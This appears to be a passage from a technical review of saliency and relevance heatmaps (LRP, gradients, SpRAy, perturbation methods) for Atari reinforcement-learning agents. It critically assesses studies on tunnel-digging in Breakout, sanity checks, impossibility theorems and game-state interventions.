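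The researchers explained the effect of memory size similarly. A very large memory holds the clumsy games from early training for a long time, so the network keeps learning from them. If the program makes one update for every step it records, a memory of 5 million steps takes 50 epochs to fill and discards nothing until then. A small memory replaces the early games quickly but holds too few examples of late, well-played boards for the network to learn much about tunnels. In both cases, the tunnel's curve seems to reflect how often the network trains on boards with a broken wall.

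### Fixed frames and uncounted tunnels

Using the same frames for every snapshot ensures that a rise in the tunnel's relevance isn't just the result of later snapshots reaching boards with bigger tunnels. That could have happened if each snapshot had produced its own frames by playing.

The disadvantage is that the early snapshots had to process boards they would never have reached themselves. A network that loses the ball after a few returns has learned nothing reliable about a half-empty wall, and its heatmap for such a board might be close to arbitrary. Lapuschkin and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to find out whether a network recognises the usefulness of a tunnel before it can build one. The curves give little sign that it does, since the researchers report that attempts to build tunnels began at about epoch 40, no later than the rise in relevance.

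That comparison is rough, however, because they didn't report how many tunnels the networks dug at any stage of training. The curves measure where the relevance went on recorded frames, and no figures support the statement about epoch 40. They could easily have measured tunnel digging by letting every snapshot play 100 games and recording how often the ball hit each column and how soon it first got above the wall.

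The count would also help interpret the relevance curve. If the agent started sending the ball to the edge columns well before the tunnel's relevance rose, the rise would be a result of the new behaviour, as the network learned the value of boards it had begun to reach. If the ball hit all the columns equally often throughout training, the tunnel might have gained relevance without any shift in strategy, just because better players keep the ball in play long enough to break through somewhere.

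### Four algorithms in the same game

Beylier and colleagues, whose study first appeared in November 2025 and in a revised version in 2026, combined this kind of counting with tests of behaviour. They did so partly in response to Atrey and colleagues, who had found that researchers rarely test what they infer from saliency maps. They call their measure an attention profile, although it consists of relevance and has nothing to do with attention in the human sense. For an object o it is

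h(o) = (1/N) Σ_x Σ_k R_k(x) · R_o^(k)(x)

Here x ranges over N frames, and k ranges over the most relevant neurons in the last hidden layer, which together account for 90 percent of that layer's relevance. R_k(x) is the relevance of neuron k for the network's output. The researchers computed R_o^(k)(x) by restarting LRP from neuron k alone, with one unit of relevance, and measuring how much of that relevance reached the object.

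Suppose two neurons have relevances of 6 and 3, and the first passes half of its relevance down to the bricks while the second passes a fifth. The bricks then get 6 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 = 3.6 out of 9, or 40 percent. The formula doesn't divide by area, so a large object can have a high share without being especially bright. This makes it risky to compare the ball's share with the bricks' share, but not to compare the bricks' share between two agents that received the same frames.

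The researchers trained ten agents with each of four algorithms: A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts a range of possible returns for each action rather than just the average. All agents had the same convolutional layers and last hidden layer. For Breakout, the listed objects were the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the score display.

Early in training, relevance moved away from the bricks and the score display and towards the ball and paddle in all four kinds of agent, before their scores improved noticeably. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the same for the ball. Later, relevance moved back to the bricks in DQN and QR-DQN but not in A2C and PPO, which led to the shares of about 60 and 20 percent mentioned earlier.

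The difference doesn't only reflect how well the agents played. The DQNs scored only about 200, but the QR-DQNs scored about 400, like the A2C and PPO agents. The four algorithms also had distinct profiles in Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman. Beylier and colleagues measured the separation with a statistic, R, that is 0 if agents trained with the same algorithm are no more alike than agents trained with different algorithms, and 1 if the groups are completely separate. R ranged from 0.80 in Pong to 0.93 in Ms. Pacman.

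### Recolouring the bricks

To find out whether the bricks' relevance had anything to do with how the agents played, the researchers changed the bricks' colour and measured the relative change in score:

Δr = (score with new colour − normal score) / normal score

An agent whose average falls from 400 to 20 has a Δr of −0.95. The researchers tested all ten agents of each kind after every million training steps, with ten games per condition. Δr approached −1 for DQN and QR-DQN and stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. As a control, they recoloured the score display and the border wall above the bricks, chosen to alter a similar number of pixels. This made little difference to any agent, so the collapse wasn't a general reaction to an unfamiliar screen.

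This is better evidence than the 2019 curves provide. In the heatmaps, two kinds of agent appeared to rely on the bricks much more than the other two, and an independent test of their play confirmed it. Of the five claims a reader might make from a heatmap, this evidence supports the second, that the network uses this object.

This evidence doesn't support the claim that the agents use the bricks to plan a tunnel, or even to aim at one. A DQN might need the bricks to estimate how many points are left, pick out the ball as it passes in front of them, or choose a column, and recolouring the whole wall could ruin its score in each case. Beylier and colleagues treated all the bricks as one object, so the 60 percent could be spread evenly over the wall or concentrated at its edges. Their list of objects left out the tunnel and the space above the wall, so any relevance there would not have appeared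 in the profile. About half of their frames came from untrained agents, which would seldom have broken through the wall.

The A2C and PPO results also make it harder to treat relevance on the wall as a sign of strategy. Those agents scored about twice as much as the DQNs with about a third of the relevance on the bricks. This may be because an agent that digs its tunnel out of habit has little need to look at the wall. Foley and colleagues' PPO agents kept sending the ball to the same part of the screen whatever the board looked like, but nobody has reported whether the agents in the recolouring test played this way.

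A closer test would recolour only the edge column and record where the ball goes. If a DQN stopped sending the ball to that column but otherwise played normally, this would be evidence that it uses the column's appearance to aim.

### Why DQNs rely on the bricks

Beylier and colleagues suspected that the replay memory, which DQN and QR-DQN have and the other two algorithms lack, was responsible. An agent with a replay memory can train on a stored step many times, so a rare but informative arrangement of bricks may influence it more than an agent that learns only from recent play. The researchers trained DQNs and QR-DQNs with memories of 100, 1,000, 100,000 and a million steps, with three agents for each setting. Only the DQNs with the two larger memories had a high share of their relevance on the bricks. The DQNs with small memories also performed better when the bricks were recoloured, although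 DQNs with small and large memories had similar scores in the normal game.

The size of the memory changed both the heatmaps and the behaviour in the same direction. This agrees with the 2019 experiments, in which larger memories led to more relevance on the tunnel region. The effect was weaker in QR-DQN, so memory size can't be the whole explanation. The algorithms also differed in other settings, such as the learning rate, and the researchers defined an "algorithm" as the learning rule together with its settings.

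### Two balls in Pong

A second experiment tested whether an object's relevance depends on its effect on the reward. Beylier and colleagues built three versions of Pong and trained A2C agents on each. The basic version had one ball. In the distractor version, a second ball bounced around without affecting the reward. In the dual version, the agent gained a point for hitting the second ball and lost one for missing it, while the first ball kept its usual rewards.

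Agents trained on the distractor version had more relevance on the first ball, and agents trained on the dual version had more on the second. The researchers then tested 20 trained agents from each version in 100 trials where the agents could reach only one of the two balls. The agents most often went for the ball with the higher relevance. The distractor agents sometimes went for the useless ball, which still had some relevance in their profiles.

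Here the heatmap agrees with the agent's choice, which can be counted. But the colour-swap control is weaker than it sounds. The main text says that swapping the balls' colours did not alter the agents' preferences. According to the appendix, the researchers trained new agents with the colours swapped and compared their profiles. This rules out brightness alone as the reason one ball got more relevance, but it doesn't show that an agent trained with the original colours would keep following the same ball after a swap.

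The distractor agents' relevance on the useless ball may also come from using it to locate the other ball. Both balls started in the middle of the screen and moved in the same horizontal direction but opposite vertical directions, so for the first part of each rally a network could work out the position of one from the other. This wouldn't explain why the agents sometimes went to hit the useless ball, which the researchers took as an unintended strategy that the score alone would not have revealed.

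### Buttons that stay in place

The dark flippers in Video Pinball raised the question of whether an agent can operate something that gets little relevance. Beylier and colleagues ran a related experiment with a simulated human arm, which had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a display. The agent received an image and proprioception, meaning information about the positions and forces of its own joints and muscles.

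In one version the buttons stayed in the same place, and in the other they shifted by 10 centimetres at random during training. The agents with moving buttons had significantly more relevance on the buttons in the image than the agents with fixed buttons. The researchers concluded that the agents with fixed buttons had learned where to reach, much like human muscle memory, and relied on proprioception and the display.

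This fits the idea that a network can store the location of a fixed object in its weights. The evidence is only moderately strong, because the agents with moving buttons did badly at the task, averaging −4.5 compared with 76.4 for the others. Part of the difference in relevance may therefore reflect whether the agents had mastered the task. Gradient maps also showed more saliency on the moving buttons, but the difference was not statistically conclusive.

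### Other heatmap methods, and the limits of counting

Beylier and colleagues repeated the main Atari and Pong measurements with gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring. All three methods reproduced the strong preference of DQN and QR-DQN for the bricks, and the preferences for one ball or the other in Pong, though the exact percentages varied. SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight in A2C and PPO agents than the other methods did, perhaps because its maps are noisy and saliency from the ball or the score display spread onto the bricks. Differences between groups of agents therefore seem fairly robust, but a figure such as 60 percent depends on the method and the list of objects used.

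The researchers also compared their fixed frames with fresh ones in Breakout. For all four algorithms, they had used 50 frames, about half from trained A2C agents and the rest from untrained ones. When they used new frames at each measurement, the final profiles and the general course of training were similar, although the shares of the ball and the bricks in DQN and QR-DQN differed for part of the training. This is also reassuring about the 2019 design, at least for large objects such as the wall. It is weaker evidence about the tunnel, because neither set of frames was chosen to include it.

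Counting relevance on each object requires someone to decide in advance what counts as an object, and that choice can bias the result. The counts also can't capture information such as the distance between the ball and the paddle or the ball's speed, which a network may depend on. The researchers kept only frames in which every object was present and none overlapped, so they excluded the moments when the ball touches a brick or the paddle.

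An object's size also affects its relevance. When the researchers doubled the size of the ball in their version of Pong, it had more relevance even before training, so that increase can't reflect anything learned. Training then changed relevance further, lowering it on the paddles, and the researchers acknowledged that they couldn't fully separate the method's bias from a real change in how the agents played. They also wrote that a profile alone cannot establish that a policy uses the objects with high relevance, so they added the behavioural tests.

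### Sorting heatmaps with SpRAy

An analyst who counts relevance only on chosen objects can miss relevance that falls elsewhere. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, to sort heatmaps without choosing objects first. It shrinks the heatmaps to a coarse grid, links each one to those most similar to it, and looks for groups with many links within them and few between them. A person then inspects the groups.

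The number of groups comes from a matrix, L = D − W. The entry w_ij of W is 1 if heatmaps i and j are linked and 0 otherwise, and D lists the number of links of each heatmap on its diagonal. If one assigns a number v_i to each heatmap, then

(Lv)_i = Σ_j w_ij (v_i − v_j)

This is zero everywhere if linked heatmaps always have the same number. When the heatmaps fall into three groups with no links between them, each group can have its own number, so there are three independent solutions and L has three eigenvalues equal to zero. Real groups usually have a few links between them, which makes these eigenvalues slightly larger than zero. Analysts therefore look for several small eigenvalues followed by a jump.

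For Breakout, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to 931 moments from one recorded game and found two to three clusters. The largest covered the early game, when the wall was mostly intact. A smaller, clearly separate cluster covered the end, when the agent had opened the tunnel and got the ball above the bricks. In Video Pinball, 941 moments formed three main clusters, one from the approach to the right-hand rollover and two from the loop on the left. In both games, the game frames themselves split into many more small clusters, largely according to when the frames occurred.

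The heatmaps thus divided the game more cleanly than the raw pictures did, and the divisions matched the phases that the researchers had already identified by eye. But separate clusters of heatmaps do not necessarily reflect different strategies. In Video Pinball, the two clusters from the left-hand loop differ in whether the ball is high or low, although the agent is doing the same thing in both. Relevance follows the ball, so the heatmaps change when the ball moves. The late cluster in Breakout could likewise form because the ball and the missing bricks have changed the picture, even if the agent's strategy has stayed the same.

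SpRAy was more useful on photographs, where it revealed something the researchers hadn't noticed. One group of aeroplane heatmaps was bright along the top and bottom edges, where the software had padded the photographs by repeating the border pixels. The researchers suspected that the classifier used plain, sky-like borders to recognise aeroplanes. When they replaced the padding with random noise, the classifier's score for "aeroplane" fell. They didn't run a similar test on the Atari games. They could, for example, have restored the wall in frames from the late Breakout cluster and checked which cluster the new heatmaps joined.

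## Whether the heatmap depends on what the network has learned

Counting and sorting heatmaps tells us something about an agent only if the maps depend on what its network has learned. But a Breakout screen has a few bright objects on a black background, so a method that simply marked bright objects would produce sensible-looking maps of the ball and paddle whatever the network had learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues illustrated the danger with an edge detector, a standard image-processing program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no neural network or training, yet its output looked strikingly like that of some saliency methods. Someone who sees the outline of a bird highlighted may think the network used that outline to recognise the bird, even if the outline comes only from the photograph.

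### Scrambling the weights

In their main test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working towards the input. At each stage, they made a new map of the same image and compared it with the original. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects this learning should change a lot. They also randomized one layer at a time, leaving the others intact, to find out which layers mattered.

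In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels. A network can memorise such labels without learning how pictures and labels are really related, so its maps should differ from those of a normally trained network.

Plain gradient maps passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which computes gradients but discards negative values during the backward pass, failed because its maps kept highlighting the same outlines when the weights were random.

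Methods that multiply the gradient by the input gave a mixed result. After the researchers scrambled several blocks of an image classifier, the maps still showed the shape of the bird in the image, although the pattern of positive and negative values had changed almost as soon as the scrambling began. The shape survives because the product is zero wherever the input is zero, whatever the gradient. The effect was strongest for images with an empty background, such as handwritten digits, and most Atari screens also have empty backgrounds.

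### Why later layers can drop out of the map

Adebayo and colleagues did not test the alpha-beta rule, but Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) did in *When Explanations Lie*. They found that maps made with α = 1 and β = 0, the setting used for the Atari agents, hardly changed when they scrambled the later layers of an image classifier, and they explained this result mathematically.

With this setting, each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons below it in shares that are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose the first of two neurons in the layer below receives 70 percent of the relevance if it all starts at neuron A and 40 percent if it all starts at neuron B, and the second receives the rest. If these two neurons divide their relevance as A and B did, the figures for the first neuron in the next layer down are 61 and 52 percent. In the layer after that they are about 58 and 56 percent,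 so it makes little difference by then whether the relevance started at A or at B.

Negative shares can prevent this. If A gave 150 percent to the first neuron and −50 percent to the second, and B did the reverse, the difference would double with every layer. The simple proportional rule allows negative shares, so it doesn't have the same problem, although its maps are noisier.

For a whole network, one can write the shares in each layer as a matrix and multiply the matrices together:

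R_pixels = Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ · R_top

Sixt and colleagues proved that a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, except in special cases such as columns that don't overlap at all. A rank-1 matrix has the form cγᵀ, where c and γ are vectors, so for any starting relevance v

(cγᵀ) · v = (γᵀv) · c

The expression in brackets on the right is a single number, so the starting relevance affects only the overall brightness of the map, and c determines the pattern. Dividing the map by its brightest pixel removes this effect on brightness.

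Sixt and colleagues gave a classifier a photograph of a cat and a dog. The map for "Persian cat" was practically identical to the map for "King Charles Spaniel", so neither map explains why the network gave one answer rather than the other.

### How far the result applies to a DQN

The classifier in that demonstration had 16 layers with weights, and a DQN of the 2015 design has only five: three convolutional and two fully connected. But Sixt and colleagues also tested a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. They started LRP from two random sets of relevance values and compared the results closer to the input. The median cosine similarity was above 0.999999, where 1 means the same pattern. We therefore can't assume that a DQN avoids the problem because it is small.

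The figure is weaker evidence against the heatmaps than it looks, because Sixt and colleagues calculated similarity separately at each location in convolutional layers. Two maps can have the same pattern at every location and still differ in the brightness of each location. Sixt and colleagues noted that such differences disappear more slowly in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones.

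In a DQN, the last convolutional layer has 7 by 7 locations. The fully connected layers determine how much relevance each location gets, and the convolutional layers then spread it only within a patch 36 pixels wide. The fully connected layers could therefore affect whether the top left of the screen is brighter than the bottom right, but they would probably have much less influence on which details are highlighted within a patch. This matters for the tunnel because a patch that covers it also covers many of the bricks around it.

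The maps depend on learning to some extent, since the tunnel's relevance rose on fixed frames and different training algorithms produced different profiles. But all layers change during training, so the differences could come entirely from the early filters.

One could settle this by scrambling only the two fully connected layers of a trained DQN and measuring the tunnel's relevance again. If the relevance hardly changed, the tunnel's brightness would mainly reflect the visual features the network had learned to detect. It would be little evidence of how the network turned those features into Q-values, and any preference for a tunnel would have to appear in that step.

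The same problem affects maps that compare two actions. The maps for "left" and "right" might look alike because both Q-values depend mostly on the expected score, or because the rule has lost the difference between them. Subtracting one map from the other doesn't restore that difference. Sixt and colleagues examined a method of this kind for image classifiers and found that the problem remained.

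*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues for a more charitable interpretation, in which such maps represent the input information that a network uses in its decision, not how important each input was. On this view, a bright tunnel would mean that the network used information about the tunnel, but its brightness would not measure how much the tunnel mattered.

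### The reply from LRP's developers

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) defended LRP against the scrambling test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Five of the six authors had also worked on the 2019 heatmap study. They started from two kinds of test that gave conflicting results. Guided backpropagation and LRP did badly on the scrambling test. But when the researchers blurred the regions that each map ranked highest, the classifier's output fell faster for these two methods than for several gradient methods, suggesting that their maps had found regions that mattered.

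Their first objection concerns how researchers measure the change in a map. A common measure, structural similarity, includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. Two maps of random noise have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is also close to zero, which counts as an excellent result in the scrambling test. A noisy method can therefore score better than a clean one without being more informative about the network, and gradients in deep ReLU networks do resemble noise.

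The second objection is that scrambling from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If these layers don't respond to a patch of grass, nothing above them can respond to it either, so the grass should stay dark in both maps. Strongly active neurons also tend to remain influential. If one group of neurons is ten times as active as another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3 percent chance of contributing more to a neuron above when the weights are random, according to the formula of Binder and colleagues. A faithful map should therefore keep some of its original pattern.

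These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. Binder and colleagues accept that a faithful map should change when the network is scrambled, and they recommend using the test only to check whether the map changes.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that the result depends on the task. On images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the correct object and passed a modified test. A game screen with few objects could make a method look less sensitive to what the network has learned than it is.

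The reply doesn't refute the argument about non-negative shares, though. The nearly identical cat and dog maps came from a single intact network, so neither noise nor leftover structure from scrambling can explain them. In their own demonstration with scrambled networks, Binder and colleagues used newer LRP rules that account for negative contributions, including the simple proportional rule in the fully connected layers. Good results with those rules don't necessarily hold for maps made with β = 0 throughout.

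The disagreement has not changed the general advice much. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to what researchers should report about their maps, still links modified propagation rules to failed sanity checks and gives guided backpropagation as its example.

### Testing perturbation maps on four DQNs

The studies so far used image classifiers. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran similar tests on DQNs that played Breakout, Space Invaders, Ms. Pacman and Frostbite. The agents were good at the first two games and bad at the others. The researchers compared five methods that alter parts of the image and measure the effect on the output:

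- Occlusion Sensitivity, which covers one patch at a time
- LIME, which divides the image into segments
- RISE, a widely used general-purpose method
- Noise Sensitivity, the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues
- SARFA, which looks for effects on one particular move

Each network was scrambled from the output layer down, and the maps were compared for 1,000 states per game. LIME's maps stayed very similar by one measure. Noise Sensitivity also depended less on the output layer than Occlusion Sensitivity did, although the two methods are closely related.

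One possible reason is that Noise Sensitivity adds up the squared changes in all the outputs. If the output weights are random, this sum is on average proportional to the squared change in the last hidden layer, so the map still marks the places where blurring disturbs that layer. To find the cause, Huber and colleagues tried two variants, one that covers patches with black instead of blurring them and one based on the chosen action, and proposed a fix.

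A map can pass the scrambling test without marking the right pixels, so they also used an insertion test. They started with a completely covered frame and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 percent of the image, beginning with those the map ranked highest. After each step, they recorded the network's output for the action it had chosen on the full frame. The faster the output rises, the larger the area under the curve, and the better the map scores. They left out the reverse test, deletion, because covering important pixels is too similar to the way these methods make their maps.

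Huber and colleagues ran the test separately for the Q-value and for the advantage of the chosen action. The methods performed considerably differently on the two, so they did not declare one method best for every purpose. The best choice depends partly on whether the aim is to explain how promising the game looks or why the agent made a particular move.

LRP was not one of the five methods, but the insertion test could be applied to its maps. Huber and colleagues used both black and random pixels as the cover, and a test of the cloud would need the random pixels. Uncovering an empty area on a black cover changes nothing, so a map that ranked the cloud highly would not score higher for it. On a random cover, the same step replaces noise with empty space, which could raise the Q-value if the network depends on that space being clear.

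Even then, a half-uncovered frame is unlike anything the agent saw in training, so its Q-values there may be unreliable. Huber and colleagues also chose each method's settings by their score on the insertion test, after trying almost 5,000 combinations. This gives every method a fair chance, but a researcher who uses the default settings may get worse maps.

### What a list of contributions leaves open

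Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. For a large class of methods, we can't tell from the number a method assigns to a feature how the model would respond if that feature changed a little, unless we know more about the model.

The theorem applies to methods with two properties. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the output and the average output on a baseline, such as a black image:

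Σ Φ_j = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Here Φ_j is the number for feature j, and X is drawn from the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the same number it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most popular methods, have both properties.

Together, the properties leave little room for information about small changes. For a model that adds up separate functions, and a baseline b consisting of a single image, they require

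Φ_j = f_j(x_j) − f_j(b_j)

This number depends on f_j at only two points. If f_j equals 5 at both, feature j gets zero, even if f_j is rising steeply at x_j. A function that passes through the same two points but is flat at x_j would also give zero.

The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value, with some of the baseline lying outside that range, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that bend in this way. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that ReLU networks of reasonable size are rich enough.

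A user's conclusion about whether the output is sensitive to a feature can be treated as a statistical test. Someone who ignores the map and answers "sensitive" at random 30 percent of the time will be right about 30 percent of the sensitive models and 70 percent of the insensitive ones, for a total of 100 percent. No way of reading a complete and linear map can guarantee a higher total for every model in the class.

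This is a worst-case guarantee, so it doesn't mean every map of a trained network is useless. Training may produce only some of the possible networks, and the maps could be informative about those. The researchers also found failures on average in experiments on eight standard datasets, where simple gradients were often more reliable for questions about small changes.

The theorem doesn't directly cover the Atari heatmaps, because LRP divides up the whole Q-value without subtracting the output for a baseline image, and the setting β = 0 breaks linearity. For example, if a network computes Q = 3a₁ − a₂ and both pixels are 1, the output is 2, and LRP assigns all of it to a₁ because only a₁ contributes positively. If 3a₁ were the whole model, a₁ would get 3, but linearity requires a₁ to get the same amount in both cases.

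Falling outside the theorem is no advantage, however. The small two-pixel network used earlier to explain LRP had a pixel with relevance 2 whose removal left the Q-value unchanged. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of defining the question precisely, changing the input many times and recording the output. This is easy to do for an Atari agent, because anyone with the network can run it on as many edited frames as they like.

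*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features tend to occur together, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. The proof relies on there being equally good models in which the features rank differently. Similarly, one DQN might rely on the tunnel and another with the same score on the missing bricks around it, so a heatmap of one trained agent may not describe another.

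### Checking a map against a known answer

A more direct way to evaluate a heatmap is to use a case where the right answer is known. In the best-known example, from the 2019 study, Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed that a classifier's heatmaps for horse photographs were bright on a source tag, a line of text in the corner of some pictures. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer detected the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the picture a horse.

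This is strong evidence that the tag affected the output, and the heatmap correctly highlighted it. But the classifier was an older type based on Fisher vectors, which summarise the local features of an image, so the heatmap's success there doesn't validate the alpha-beta rule in a DQN. The tag was also easy to remove without altering the horse. The same test isn't possible for the cloud above the bricks, because that area is already empty.

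Greydanus and colleagues planted a cue in the game, which gave them a known answer to check their maps against, but researchers usually have to find a substitute. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) used human eye movements. They trained agents with PPO, adding an attention module between the convolutional and fully connected layers, and drew maps from the module's activity. The agents played six games, including Breakout, about as well as agents without the module. When the maps were compared with recordings of where people looked while playing, the networks predicted human gaze much better than chance.

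Nikulin and colleagues cite earlier work in which two standard models of visual prominence predicted human gaze no better than chance, which suggests that matching gaze takes more than marking whatever stands out. But if a trained network beats chance, that is only weak evidence that its heatmap depends on what it has learned, since the architecture alone can make moving objects stand out. Maps from an untrained copy of the same network would be a better comparison.

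Human gaze is also a poor guide to what affects a network's decisions. People see fine detail only near the centre of their vision, so they have to move their eyes, while a DQN receives every pixel at once. A player may watch the ball and keep track of the paddle without looking at it. An agent might use the digits of the score display, which a person would have little reason to watch during a rally. An accurate map of that agent would highlight the score and therefore differ from the gaze recordings.

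Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, built a system whose workings are completely known. They recreated the Atari console in software so that gradients can pass from the picture back to the game's memory, its program and the joystick. On all 64 games they tested, the memory and screen exactly matched those of an established emulator.

One of their examples shows how a gradient map can mislead. In Space Invaders, pushing the joystick right moves the player's cannon, but the cannon's position is a whole number, so an infinitesimal push doesn't change it and the ordinary gradient is exactly zero. A map based on that gradient would suggest the joystick has no effect on the screen. When the researchers let the position vary smoothly in the gradient calculation, all the gradient for "right" fell on the cannon, and the calculation correctly distinguished right from left.

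The emulator can't show whether the blank gradient maps of the Breakout tunnel are misleading in the same way. Maier and colleagues explain how the console turns a joystick movement into pixels, and they say that they neither study a learned agent nor rank heatmap methods. Someone who trained a DQN on their emulator would know what produced all the pixels the network received, but would still have to find out how the network used them.

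## Changing the game to test the reading

Someone who claims that a DQN aims at the tunnel is also predicting that it would aim at the other side if the tunnel were there, even though such a board may never come up in an ordinary game. Atrey and colleagues surveyed published claims and found that researchers had rarely run such tests. They then turned this idea into a general method for testing what people infer from saliency maps.

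### A claim that can fail

The method starts by rewriting the interpretation in a fixed form:

{concept X} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

For Breakout, they inferred from the salience of the bricks that the agent has learned to identify a partially complete tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it.

A sentence like "the agent is aiming at the tunnel" combines these three parts, although each needs different evidence. A saliency map shows whether X is salient, and a log of the game shows whether the agent does B. R is hidden inside the network, so researchers must infer it from how the map and the play respond when the game changes. A trained network's weights stay the same during play, so if R is the reason the tunnel is bright on the map, the tunnel should stay bright after researchers move it.

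### Editing the game and blurring the picture

Blurring part of the screen is also an intervention, but it changes the picture after the game has drawn it. The game draws each picture from the game state, its record of where the ball, paddle and bricks are. Blurring the ball doesn't change its position in that record. It also gives the network a picture that the game could never have drawn, and the network's output for such a picture may not mean much.

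If the researcher edits the game state instead, the game draws the changed scene by its usual rules and can continue from there. The researcher can then see what the agent does as well as how the saliency map changes. Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox, a remake of three Atari games that can pause a game, export its state, and resume after somebody has edited it (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019).

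The source code of the original Atari games isn't public, so researchers who want to edit them have to find the right cells in the console's memory. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Pong, which stores the position of the opponent's paddle in two cells and overwrites one of them at the next step. Editing the overwritten cell has no effect, and a researcher who didn't check might conclude that the agent had ignored the change.

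Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. A distortion, such as a blur, alters the pixels but not the game. A semantics-preserving change alters the game but keeps the concept under test. Mirroring the wall, for example, preserves the tunnel. A "fat-hand" change alters more than the researcher intended. For example, deleting a column of bricks to make a tunnel also leaves fewer bricks to hit, and either the tunnel or the missing bricks could affect the Q-value.

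A correctly rendered frame can still be unfamiliar to the network. The game can render any wall, including ones the agent would never produce by playing, and the network's response to those may be as arbitrary as its response to a blur.

### Moving the tunnel

In the Breakout experiment, Atrey and colleagues used an agent trained with A2C for 40 million steps, with the network layout of the 2015 DQN. They started from a frame whose saliency map showed a bright pattern around the tunnel. When they mirrored the wall, the pattern did not reappear around the tunnel's new position, even if they also mirrored the ball and paddle.

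The researchers also slid the wall sideways. The tunnel became fainter on the heatmap when it moved left and brighter when it moved right. The paddle was on the right in this frame, so its distance from the tunnel might have explained the change. To test this, they moved the ball and paddle to the far left too, but the saliency still did not match the original. They concluded that the brightness depended heavily on location, and that a tunnel forming just before an area lights up does not show that the tunnel caused the area to light up.

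This is good evidence against the idea that the agent recognises a tunnel wherever it is. But it comes from one trained model and a few edited frames, and unlike the other two experiments, this one includes no correlations or significance tests.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers did not measure where the ball went. They hypothesized that the agent would ultimately hit the ball towards the tunnel, but they reported only saliency. An agent could aim at the moved tunnel even if its saliency map looked different, or send the ball somewhere else with the same map.

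Suppose an agent always opens a tunnel in the leftmost column and has never encountered one on the right. Like a DQN, it has separate weights for each part of the screen, so it can learn the value of a gap on the left without learning anything about gaps elsewhere. Mirroring the wall makes the bright patch disappear, so the agent fails the test. But it still opens tunnels and scores from them in ordinary games, so it has a tunnel strategy.

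Lapuschkin and colleagues similarly wrote that their DQN targeted the leftmost column and had learned to make a tunnel there, not that it could use a tunnel anywhere. The mirrored-wall experiment therefore refutes the general claim that the A2C agent has learned what a tunnel is and aims at any tunnel it sees. It neither refutes nor supports the narrower claim that an agent tunnels at one particular place.

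It is also uncertain how far the result applies to a DQN. Beylier and colleagues found that A2C agents and DQNs relied on the bricks to very different degrees. Atrey and colleagues also made their maps with gradients, blurring and object masking, not LRP. But the two kinds of agent had the same network layout, so a DQN's response to the tunnel may well depend on location too.

### A false score in Amidar

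Amidar is a maze game like Pac-Man, in which the player has to cover every passage while avoiding enemies. In the saliency maps, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. This is plausible because Amidar is deterministic. An agent that repeats the same moves will always have the same score at the same point, so it can use the score to tell how far into the game it is.

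They tested this by falsifying the displayed score in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- changing it to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at one value between 0 and 200 for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and lowering it by 1 to 20 at every step

They recorded reward and saliency over the first 1,000 steps, averaged over 50 samples. The false scores made the agent play worse to varying degrees, usually because it died early, but the score's saliency followed nearly the same course as in the normal game. With object masking, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 for the fixed score to 0.274 for the resets, so even the highest correlation accounts for less than 8 percent of the variation.

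The main text reports only one of the four correlations as statistically significant, but the appendix reports three. The discrepancy makes little difference to the conclusion, because even a weak correlation can be significant with about 1,000 time steps. When an agent died early, the researchers set its saliency to zero and kept its last reward for the remaining steps, which could have produced some correlation by itself.

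Atrey and colleagues correctly concluded that saliency does not determine behaviour, since similar maps accompanied good and bad play. Their experiment also supports the more modest claim that the network uses the score. The maps marked the score as important, and the agent played differently when the researchers changed it. A faithful map should mark the score whether it is true or false, because an agent misled by a false score depends on it as much as one guided by the true score.

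It remains unclear whether the score guides the agent's route. An agent that used the score to track how far along its route it was would get lost when the displayed score was wrong, and would earn less reward. But an agent that was merely disturbed by unfamiliar digits would also earn less. To distinguish these cases, the researchers would have needed to compare the agent's paths, for example by showing it the score from a later point in its route and checking whether it made the moves that belonged there.

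### Near and distant enemies

Atrey and colleagues had the impression that enemies became brighter on the maps when they were close to the player. They hypothesized that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoided them.

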